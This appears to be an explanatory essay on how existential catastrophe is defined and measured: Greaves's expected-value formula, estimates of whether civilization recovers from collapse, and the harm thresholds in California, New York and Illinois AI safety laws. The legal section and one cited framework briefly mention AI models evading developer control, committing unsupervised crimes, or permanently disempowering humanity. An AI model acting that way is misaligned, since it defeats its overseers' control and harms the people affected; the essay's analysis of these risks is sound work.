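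*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests the definitions on two imaginary regimes. One takes over the world, makes escape impossible, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

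The other regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. It seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons. But if humanity escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential is a matter of degree, and redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. By value they mean whatever people care about and want in the world.

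In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returns to potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This happens when humanity gets locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, one without civilization, or one whose civilization is stuck in a terrible form. He deliberately leaves open exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential.

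### Extinction and the value actually lost

Greaves examines how each of these definitions could be made precise. In her view, the best version of the extinction definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this version, humanity's end would not count if it had successors, even of a different species or on a different planet. But the definition leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild, a permanent world tyranny, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, all of which could be nearly as bad as extinction.

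An obvious way to define existential catastrophe is to count any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves defines that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

One drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened. A dictatorship that took over the world and seemed permanent might still fall in ten years, in which case little would have been lost. The definition also has the strange result that a trivial act can count as an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road would qualify if the small delay affected which children people later conceived and, a century on, one of their descendants became a permanent world dictator.

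Greaves considers counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as people might count the deaths in a tsunami. That would exclude the road-crossing, but also nearly everything else, because most of the harm from an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole future. She could instead require the harm to be reasonably predictable, but then using expected value from the start would be simpler.

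### The fraction α

Greaves's formula compares the event with extinction. Let E be the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction below 1. In words, the event must remove more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove.

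Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units now and would have a value of 0 after extinction. If α is 90 per cent, an event qualifies as an existential catastrophe when it reduces the expected value to below 10. If α is 50 per cent, it qualifies when it reduces the expected value to below 50. An event that left 30 would therefore qualify at 50 per cent but not at 90 per cent.

So this definition has a cutoff too, and it is no less arbitrary than Bostrom's 15 per cent. Greaves describes the value of α as "somewhat vague or arbitrary", suggests 90 per cent, and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

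The formula also needs a source of probabilities. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those that the available evidence supports. She illustrates a difficulty with this choice using the example of a world dictatorship that only its inner circle knows is permanent. Suppose the public reasonably sees a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, and values the future at 0 if it is and 100 if it is not. The expected value is then 90. A leaked document proving that the regime is permanent would reduce the expected value to 0, so the leak itself would seem to be an existential catastrophe.

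To avoid this, Greaves uses what philosophers call counterfactual imaging, which considers what the leak would cause rather than what people would learn from it. Leaking a document doesn't make a regime permanent, so on this approach the expected value stays at 90 and the leak is not a catastrophe. She admits that the simpler method might not lead anyone to misallocate resources, because people probably couldn't make such bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

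Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective probabilities, which can change whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a version of 1945 in which a nuclear explosion would certainly ignite the atmosphere, but careful calculation puts the chance at 1 per cent. Going ahead with the test reduces the future's expected value by only about 1 per cent on the evidence available, far below either of Greaves's cutoffs, but by 100 per cent on the objective probabilities. The fire itself would count as an existential catastrophe under both approaches.

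### A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow

If humanity's potential means the value of the best future still possible, as many people would naturally assume, it does not fall when that future becomes very unlikely but remains possible. Greaves tests this reading with a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because the regime might fall.

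The expected value, however, has fallen from 100 to

(0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 0) = 1.

The takeover has removed 99 per cent of what extinction would remove, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the value of the best future still possible at 100.

| Chance of overthrow | Value of a future under the regime | Expected value after the takeover | Loss, as a share of the loss from extinction | Qualifies at α = 50%? | Qualifies at α = 90%? |
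| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 20 | 20.8 | 79% | Yes | No |
| 30% | 0 | 30 | 70% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 0 | 60 | 40% | No | No |
| 1% | −50 | −48.5 | 149% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, life under the regime is so bad that the takeover is worse than extinction.

Greaves also objects to measuring the best future still possible because, strictly speaking, it may never change. Even after extinction, there is an extremely small chance that a quantum fluctuation would put every atom back in place. One could reply that only realistic possibilities should count, but a realistic possibility is one whose probability is high enough, and expected value already takes probabilities into account.

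She also rejects defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This definition would exclude many of the catastrophes that worry people, including permanent dictatorships, because in them humanity does not act as well as it can. She concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same thing as expected value.

If the regime does fall, the expected value rises from 1 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. If escape becomes impossible instead, they count a second existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of its remaining expected value, even though the loss is only one unit of the original hundred. When a definition measures loss as a fraction of the value that remains, the absolute loss needed to qualify shrinks as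 humanity's prospects get worse.

### What a permanence condition adds

The formula as it stands doesn't require the loss to last. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, during this century, creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them for their whole lives. These people have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

If the future is worth 100 and the suffering is worth −100, the total is 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct, so the episode is an existential catastrophe according to the formula. But someone looking ahead from 2200 would still expect a future worth nearly 100.

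Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case by requiring a permanent loss. One way to test for permanence is to ask, for every later date, whether the event has removed a large fraction of the expected value from that date onwards. The sadist case fails this test for dates from 2200 onwards. A world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow passes if judged at the time of the takeover, when the prospects for every later century are 99 per cent worse.

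The condition excludes a case assumed to be as bad as extinction. Greaves accepts this because the case is unrealistic and she wants the term to draw attention to dangers people actually face. Someone deciding which disasters to prevent would still have strong reason to stop the sadist.

### Why death tolls give different answers

A coup that killed 10,000 people and led to a permanent world tyranny could be an existential catastrophe, although it would kill only about 0.0001 per cent of humanity. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.25 billion people, would not be close to an existential catastrophe if the survivors repaired all the damage. Those deaths would equal about one eight-millionth of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate.

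A disaster that large might also reduce the chance of a good future. A reduction of one percentage point would mean an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, or 80,000 times the number of people the disaster killed. This is only about 1 per cent of the future's expected value, far short of an α of 50 per cent. To reach that cutoff, the disaster would have to roughly halve humanity's prospects, and whether it did would depend mainly on the chance of recovery.

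### Does the future have that much value?

Greaves's formula uses extinction as its benchmark, but not everyone agrees that extinction would be enormously bad. The usual argument that it would be relies on the total view in population ethics, which measures how good an outcome is by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On some other views, people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. Some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humans do so much harm to animals that our extinction would be an improvement.

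These views reduce the estimated loss and also change which disasters qualify. If only people alive today matter, the loss from extinction is the rest of their lives, and a disaster that killed a random half of them would cause about half that loss, ignoring the harm to survivors. With α at 50 per cent, Greaves's measure then reverts to a death toll with a threshold of about half of humanity.

The formula fails if extinction would be an improvement. If the future is worth −10, extinction is worth 0 and α is 50 per cent, the right-hand side of the inequality is −5, so even an event that raised the future's value by 4 units, to −6, would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognizes that people who think extinction would be an improvement need another benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be. She thinks most of them would still regard a permanent world tyranny as an existential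 catastrophe.

Bostrom replies that many other moral views also give reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. One might value humanity's shared projects, such as science and the pursuit of justice, or feel a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. He also argues that if we don't yet know what is most valuable, we should keep our options open until we understand more, and an existential catastrophe would close them off.

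These replies give reasons to prevent extinction, but unlike the arithmetic of 10¹⁶ lives, they do not show that extinction would be far worse than anything else. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint about Ord's book, finding his case for caring about the long-term future incomplete.

### One vision of the future

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the standard definitions have a particular utopia built into them. They call this the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that total welfare is what matters, and that the distant future should often take priority over the present. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

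Bostrom's classification counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, which includes a future in which people live sustainably and equitably on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people would find it bizarre to put that future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Bostrom estimates that the billion quiet years would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, while a civilization that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If one simply adds up lives and accepts the larger estimate, the quiet future contains only one part in 10³⁶ of the lives that were possible, and the difference between it and extinction is negligible.

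The charge is weaker against definitions based on expected value, because these don't specify what is valuable. Someone who thinks a peaceful billion years on Earth would be close to ideal can use that judgement in Greaves's formula, and such a future will not count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp consider these definitions very similar to Bostrom's but more abstract, and worry that the abstraction hides the assumptions researchers make. That is a fair worry about how people use the formula, but it doesn't show that the formula itself favours one kind of future.

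They recommend studying catastrophes and extinction separately from the question of what makes them good or bad, and letting a wider public judge which risks are worth taking. Kemp and his colleagues had already moved in this direction by setting death-toll thresholds of 10 and 25 per cent for climate disasters.

Greaves points out, however, that the only existing definition free of value judgements is limited to extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. Researchers don't need to take a position on ethics to study how a regime might make itself permanent, but they do need some view about what matters to decide whether life under it would be a catastrophe.

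### Futures between worthless and near-best

Bostrom suggested that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that the rule makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it.

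They illustrate what can go wrong with a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and loss of diversity would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript 0 for a world without the government and 1 for a world with it. The change in expected value is

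(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀) = (0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4.

Maxipok includes only the first term, so it recommends the government. The 5 per cent figure is made up, and the government would be worth having if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1 per cent.

MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's suggestion that sufficiently good civilizations might all drift towards the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might take steps to avoid finding out.

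Another defence is that value has a ceiling, which a large and happy society would nearly reach. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are.

The best uses of resources could also be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, which would make any future short of the best almost worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence that experiences vary a great deal. But people do not seem willing to give up ten wonderful years for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten perfect ones.

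Their strongest argument is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If those who use resources well control 40 per cent and the rest produce little of value, the future will be worth about 40 per cent as much as the best possible one. A peace treaty or a constitution could change that share by a few percentage points, and so matter greatly without being an existential catastrophe.

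The choice of α matters more if futures can have intermediate values, such as 20, 40 or 70, because whether an event destroyed the future's value then often depends on α, even in hindsight. If every future were worth either 0 or 100, people looking back could agree on the answer whatever α they had chosen. MacAskill and Assadi propose paying attention to "grand challenges", whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Like α, this threshold is a matter of choice, and it is 500 times lower than an α of 50 per cent.

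A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post setting out the argument, replies that Bostrom needs only a weaker claim. The commenter suggests that perhaps most of the harmful arrangements that could become permanent would leave the future less than a tenth as good, which would make them existential catastrophes even with α at 90 per cent. This may be true of dictatorships, but it is harder to believe of a slightly unfair division of space.

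How good the future is likely to be also matters. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10 per cent of the best feasible future. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value today is 8 per cent of the best. Greaves measures losses from what humanity can currently expect, which avoids counting the other 92 per cent as already lost before any catastrophe.

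### Survival, capacity and agency

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed describing outcomes along three dimensions instead of on one scale. Their subject is catastrophe caused by AI, but the scheme would work for other causes. The dimensions are whether humans survive biologically, whether civilization keeps the capacity it needs for a viable future, and whether people keep meaningful influence over its direction. The corresponding existential outcomes are extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment.

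A single number would hide how losses differ across these dimensions. A prosperous population that has permanently lost control of its future does well on the first dimension and badly on the third. A terrible disaster may kill far more people but leave survivors who can still rebuild, govern themselves and keep their influence.

The three outcomes can overlap, so the chance of at least one is not always the sum of their probabilities. If a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of leading to each, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent if they always occur together, about 27 per cent if they are independent, and 30 per cent if they never occur together. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume independence, since the same failure could easily cause more than one.

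Their scheme gives no numerical threshold, but someone still has to decide how much capacity is sufficient and how much influence is meaningful. They represent influence on a scale from 0 to 1 without saying where on it disempowerment begins, and they acknowledge that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. The scheme also can't rank a free society of farmers against a rich society governed by machines, whereas Greaves's formula can if someone assigns values to both.

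Classifying an event as any of the three outcomes also requires predicting what happens later. Two societies could lose the same factories, institutions and freedoms, and only one of them might ever get them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date proves that a collapse is irreversible.

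## Civilizational collapse: the probability of never recovering

The long-run harm from a disaster depends heavily on whether the survivors rebuild. One way to measure severity is the non-recovery probability, r(x), the chance that civilization never regains its former capacity after damage of size x. Here x is the share of humanity killed, but it could also be the share of factories or farmland destroyed. If humanity is certain to recover from losing half its members, r(50%) is 0, while r is 1 for extinction.

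### Parfit's assumption

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit called the difference between the two wars "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He wrote that if the possible history of civilization were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. He expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because they would regret the lost happiness, and people who care more about science, art and moral progress to agree because they would regret that the highest achievements never came.

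Both groups have to assume that the 1 per cent who survive the smaller war eventually rebuild, and Parfit does not discuss how likely that is. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, challenges the assumption. If the survivors' descendants stayed few and never regained modern science and industry, the smaller war might prevent almost as many future lives as extinction would.

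### How people judge the comparison

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him. The study used a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, instead of Parfit's 99 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80 per cent killed, and everyone killed. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

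The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and repeated the study with 855 Americans. The table shows the share who saw a greater difference between 80 and 100 per cent than between 0 and 80.

| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard wording | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
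| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors recover and a far better world follows | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit expected, most people disagreed with him under the standard wording. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. In the US sample, the result for sterilization did not differ significantly from the result for the standard wording. Oxford students gave similar answers: 37 per cent agreed with Parfit under the standard wording, and 77 per cent did when a far better world followed. Among 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86 per cent agreed with him under the standard wording.

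The versions also differ in what they imply about r. The standard wording does not mention recovery, the reminder says it is possible, and the last version says it happens. Someone who doubted that the survivors would recover could reasonably think that losing 80 per cent was nearly as bad as extinction. The rise from 50 to 77 per cent may therefore partly reflect confidence in recovery, although Schubert and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the future. An experiment that varied only the stated chance of recovery could separate these two explanations.

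People do seem to care about the long-term loss when asked about it directly. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction is bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations, and the pain of those who die.

### From r to expected value

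Let humanity's future be worth 1 without the disaster. Suppose that it is worth about nothing if civilization never recovers, and 1 − s if it does, where s is the fraction lost even with recovery. The expected value after the disaster is then (1 − r)(1 − s), so the expected fraction lost is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s) = r + (1 − r)s.

The deaths, the delay, and any lasting damage to the quality of the future all count towards s. Delay alone adds very little, since a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years. Worse values or institutions could add much more. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, summarized his view in a comment on Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* He thinks unrecoverable collapse (r) is unlikely but possible, and he is more worried about which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world (part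 of s).

The formula also shows what Parfit's claim requires. If the smaller war destroys a fraction L of the future's value, extinction destroys the remaining 1 − L. The second loss is greater than the first only if L is below 50 per cent, and more than ten times as great only if L is below about 9 per cent. If s is negligible, L is r(99%).

Treating an unrecovered future as worthless is a simplification. If Earth had a constant population of 80 million for a billion years and each person lived a century, there would be 8 × 10¹⁴ lives, or 8 per cent of Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶. If an unrecovered future is worth u, the first term of the formula becomes r(1 − u).

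### Would the survivors die out?

Civilization could fail to recover because the survivors die out soon after the disaster, or because they live on without rebuilding. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* examines the first possibility. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, failing together for more than six months.

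She thinks that extinction within about a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely" if a pandemic killed half of humanity but left infrastructure and the climate intact. Survivors could live on existing stocks while they learned to farm, hunt and gather. She considers extinction very unlikely after a nuclear winter that killed 90 per cent of people, and fairly unlikely after a combination of nuclear and biological weapons that killed 99.99 per cent. At a best guess, she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

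One of her arguments is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If each of n groups has an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. If eight million survivors formed 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same chance for each, it would be 45 per cent, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so vulnerable.

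The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that any correlation between them would make extinction more likely. For example, if there is a 5 per cent chance of a decades-long worldwide harvest failure that would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are.

### Would they rebuild?

In a draft on technological stagnation, Rodriguez estimates how long survivors would take to regain modern technology, and how likely a natural disaster would be to wipe them out first. Our species took roughly 250,000 years to get there the first time. She expects leftover tools, books and skills to make recovery much faster, taking between 100 years on her most optimistic guess and 33,000 on her most pessimistic. From the time that the genus *Homo* has survived, she puts the natural risk of extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year.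 If recovery takes T years, then

r ≈ 1 − e^(−T/870,000).

This gives about 0.01 per cent for 100 years and 3.7 per cent for 33,000 years. Her published odds of recovery imply a similar range, 0.01 to 3 per cent. If the survivors had no head start and needed the full 250,000 years, r would be only 25 per cent.

These figures are low largely because the method assumes that people who avoid extinction always rebuild eventually. Agriculture arose independently in several regions, which suggests that it would do so again in a suitable climate. But the industrial revolution happened only once and spread too quickly to show whether other societies would have industrialized on their own, and historians disagree about how much luck was involved. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to reindustrialize without easily accessible coal.

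Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

The historical record is only a loose guide. Jehn (2024) estimates that societies take about 500 to 2,000 years to recover from a severe downturn, but stresses that the data are sparse. Recovery times are also available only for societies that recovered. In an interview reprinted in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Ord considers the lifespans of past civilizations almost irrelevant because their collapses were local. The fall of Rome, for example, did not affect China.

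Population growth is another uncertainty. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the rate Rodriguez assumes for farming societies, it would return to its old size about 16 years after losing 15 per cent, 70 years after losing 50 per cent, and 460 years after losing 99 per cent. But it might not grow. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) points out that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population quickly, and that a small population is more vulnerable to extinction. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the last, 83 million survivors would shrink to about a million in roughly 460 years. However, poor farming societies have usually had high birth rates, so survivors who lost modern technology might have larger families than people do now.

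### How wide the estimates are

In the same interview, Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9 per cent, while others see a 90 per cent chance of no recovery, so estimates of r range from 0.1 to 90 per cent. He says there is "very little actual information" on the subject, but he finds the pessimistic end hard to believe because civilization has arisen independently more than five times.

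Some of this disagreement may be about what recovery means. Ord is thinking of a collapse that leaves the world without civilization, as it was 15,000 years ago, while other researchers ask whether a pre-industrial world would regain industry. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) finds that writers use "recovery" for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. A definition that requires people to regain more will give a higher r for the same disaster.

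Arepo also argues that "unrecoverable" is a matter of probability. Ord's own test is probabilistic, since it counts a collapse as an existential catastrophe if humanity is then more likely to go extinct than to return to civilization. This amounts to a 50 per cent cutoff for r, which is the same as setting Greaves's α at 50 per cent when s is negligible and an unrecovered future is worthless.

### Fifteen, 50 and 99 per cent killed

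Rodriguez's 3 per cent and the figures Ord mentions apply only after a collapse, and a disaster that kills many people might not cause one. So r(x) is the chance that x causes a collapse, multiplied by the chance that civilization never recovers from it. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the world economy to collapse if 40 per cent of people die or stop working. Rodriguez thinks critical systems would probably keep running in some places even after 50 per cent had died.

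The chances of collapse and the values of s in the table are illustrative assumptions. The last three columns show the expected fraction of the future's value lost if 0.1, 3 or 90 per cent of collapses are permanent. The 3 per cent comes from the pessimistic end of Rodriguez's range, and the other two are the extremes that Ord reports.

| Share killed | Chance of collapse (assumed) | s (assumed) | Loss if 0.1% are permanent | Loss if 3% are permanent | Loss if 90% are permanent |
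| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 1% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 99% | 100% | 5% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 90.5% |

If a war kills 99 per cent of people and 3 per cent of collapses are permanent, for example, r is 0.03 and the loss is 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.05), or 7.9 per cent. The gap between this war and one that kills everyone is then about twelve times the gap between peace and this war, as Parfit would expect. If 90 per cent of collapses are permanent, he is wrong, because the smaller war already destroys most of the future's value.

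In the optimistic column, nearly all of the loss comes from s, which researchers have studied even less than r. Even in the middle column, s accounts for more of the loss than r at every death toll. A careful estimate of r can therefore give a poor estimate of the total loss.

### When the dangerous knowledge survives

r depends on the technology that caused the damage as well as on x, because two disasters that kill the same number of people can leave very different chances of recovery. A pandemic leaves roads, machines and fields intact, whereas extreme warming could keep farming difficult for longer than our species has existed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher David Denkenberger is fairly optimistic about recovery but mentions the possible loss of the grass family, which includes wheat and maize and has fed most civilizations.

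Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario illustrates another, less obvious obstacle to recovery. In his pessimistic version, people fight civil wars with home-made nuclear bombs until society is too reduced for anyone to build more. Survivors remember how the bombs worked and pass the knowledge on, so once their descendants can make sheet glass and electric generators again, they can also make bombs. If they had forgotten how, they would rediscover it when they resumed nuclear physics. Civilization therefore can't regain its former capacity without passing through a stage where people can build these bombs again.

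A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that on each attempt to rebuild, humanity has a 3 per cent chance of dying out before it reaches the dangerous stage. If it gets there, it has a chance h of handling the danger and recovering fully, and otherwise collapses and starts again. The chance that it ever recovers is

0.97h ÷ [1 − 0.97(1 − h)].

If h is 100 per cent, as it might be after an asteroid strike that leaves no dangerous knowledge behind, r is 3 per cent. If h is 10 per cent, r is 24 per cent, and if h is 1 per cent, r is 76 per cent. The initial death toll could be the same in all three cases.

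The model keeps h constant, but survivors might learn from the first collapse. A society that remembered why its ancestors' cities burned might accept strict controls on glass and batteries from the start. Surviving knowledge also helps people rebuild, and it is one of Rodriguez's main reasons for expecting a fast recovery. However, the libraries that teach survivors to make fertilizer could also teach them to make bombs.

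### Using r as a measure of severity

The main advantage of r over a death toll is that it distinguishes permanent losses from temporary ones. People who disagree about ethics could also, in principle, agree on r if they first agreed on what counts as recovery. They would need a view about the value of the future only when they used r to calculate an expected loss.

But nobody can observe r. A recovery shows only that recovery was possible, and, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, a long failure to recover does not prove that the collapse is permanent. According to A Happier World, the city of Rome did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the western empire fell. In the year 1000, five centuries without recovery would have seemed like evidence that the city would never recover. Estimates of r for a worldwide collapse therefore depend on models and analogies.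 If lawmakers wrote a cutoff for r into a statute, they would have no agreed way to tell whether a technology exceeded it.

The metric also gives little weight to deaths that don't affect recovery. Suppose we had to choose between a vaccine that would certainly save a billion people, in a pandemic from which humanity would recover anyway, and a seed vault that would lower the chance of permanent collapse by one in a million. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the vault would save ten billion lives in expectation, ten times as many as the vaccine. The vaccine wouldn't change r at all. Most people would surely still choose the vaccine. Anyone who asks the public to accept surveillance or a world government to prevent a disaster will have to tell them how many people the disaster would kill, as well as whether civilization would recover.

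## AI safety law: fifty deaths or a billion dollars

US state laws on AI measure harm by the number of people killed or seriously injured and the value of property lost. A court can check both, unlike the chance that civilization never recovers. California, New York and Illinois all set the cutoff at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Fifteen per cent of humanity is about 25 million times as many people as 50.

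### Three laws with one definition

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in either case from a single incident. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

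Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the RAISE Act's original threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, though serious injuries also counted towards the 100. Lawmakers then replaced most of the text, and the amended bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

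The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
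| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What California's definition covers

Harm counts under SB 53 only if the model does at least one of these things:

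- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes disasters that come about in any other way, however large. If the operators of a power grid followed a model's bad advice and caused a blackout that killed 500 people, the deaths would not count, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit an unsupervised crime or escape anyone's control.

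*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains why the list is so short. An expert group convened by the governor had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond that already posed by earlier technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each item on the list used to require expert knowledge.

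The exclusions partly follow the same reasoning. Information doesn't count if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. Lawful activity by the federal government is also exempt, so a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model could kill hundreds of people without meeting the definition. The last exclusion covers harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

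Property can be tangible or intangible, so the term probably covers stolen cryptocurrency and trade secrets as well as wrecked buildings. A fall in share value does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a company's equipment and the company's market value fell by $5 billion in response, the legal loss would be $300 million, well below the $1 billion cutoff.

### One attack or twenty-one

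The single-incident rule can decide whether a given number of victims is a catastrophe. Imagine that a frontier model gives a small group expert-level help in making a nerve agent, using information they could not have found elsewhere. They release it on an underground railway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 50, which is roughly the toll of the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so there are 63 victims and the attack passes. (The common shorthand of "50 deaths" is misleading here, since 13 deaths alone would not be nearly enough.)

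Suppose the same model gives the same help to 21 people who have never met, and each of them carries out an attack that kills or seriously injures three people. There are again 63 victims, and the model has contributed just as much to their deaths and injuries. But each incident has only three victims, so none meets the threshold.

SB 53 does not define "incident" on its own, and some cases would be hard to classify. If one person obtained the recipe from the model and posted it online, and 21 strangers used it, a lawyer could argue that the original conversation was a single incident that harmed all 63 victims. Similarly, if an AI agent stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, for a total of $2 billion, a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 100,000.

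The rule has a good practical purpose, since without it the most widely used models could all count as catastrophic risks simply because they are popular, and the category would no longer pick out unusually dangerous ones. For example, if a billion people use a model and one in ten million of them is seriously injured each year through a listed cause, that makes 100 victims a year.

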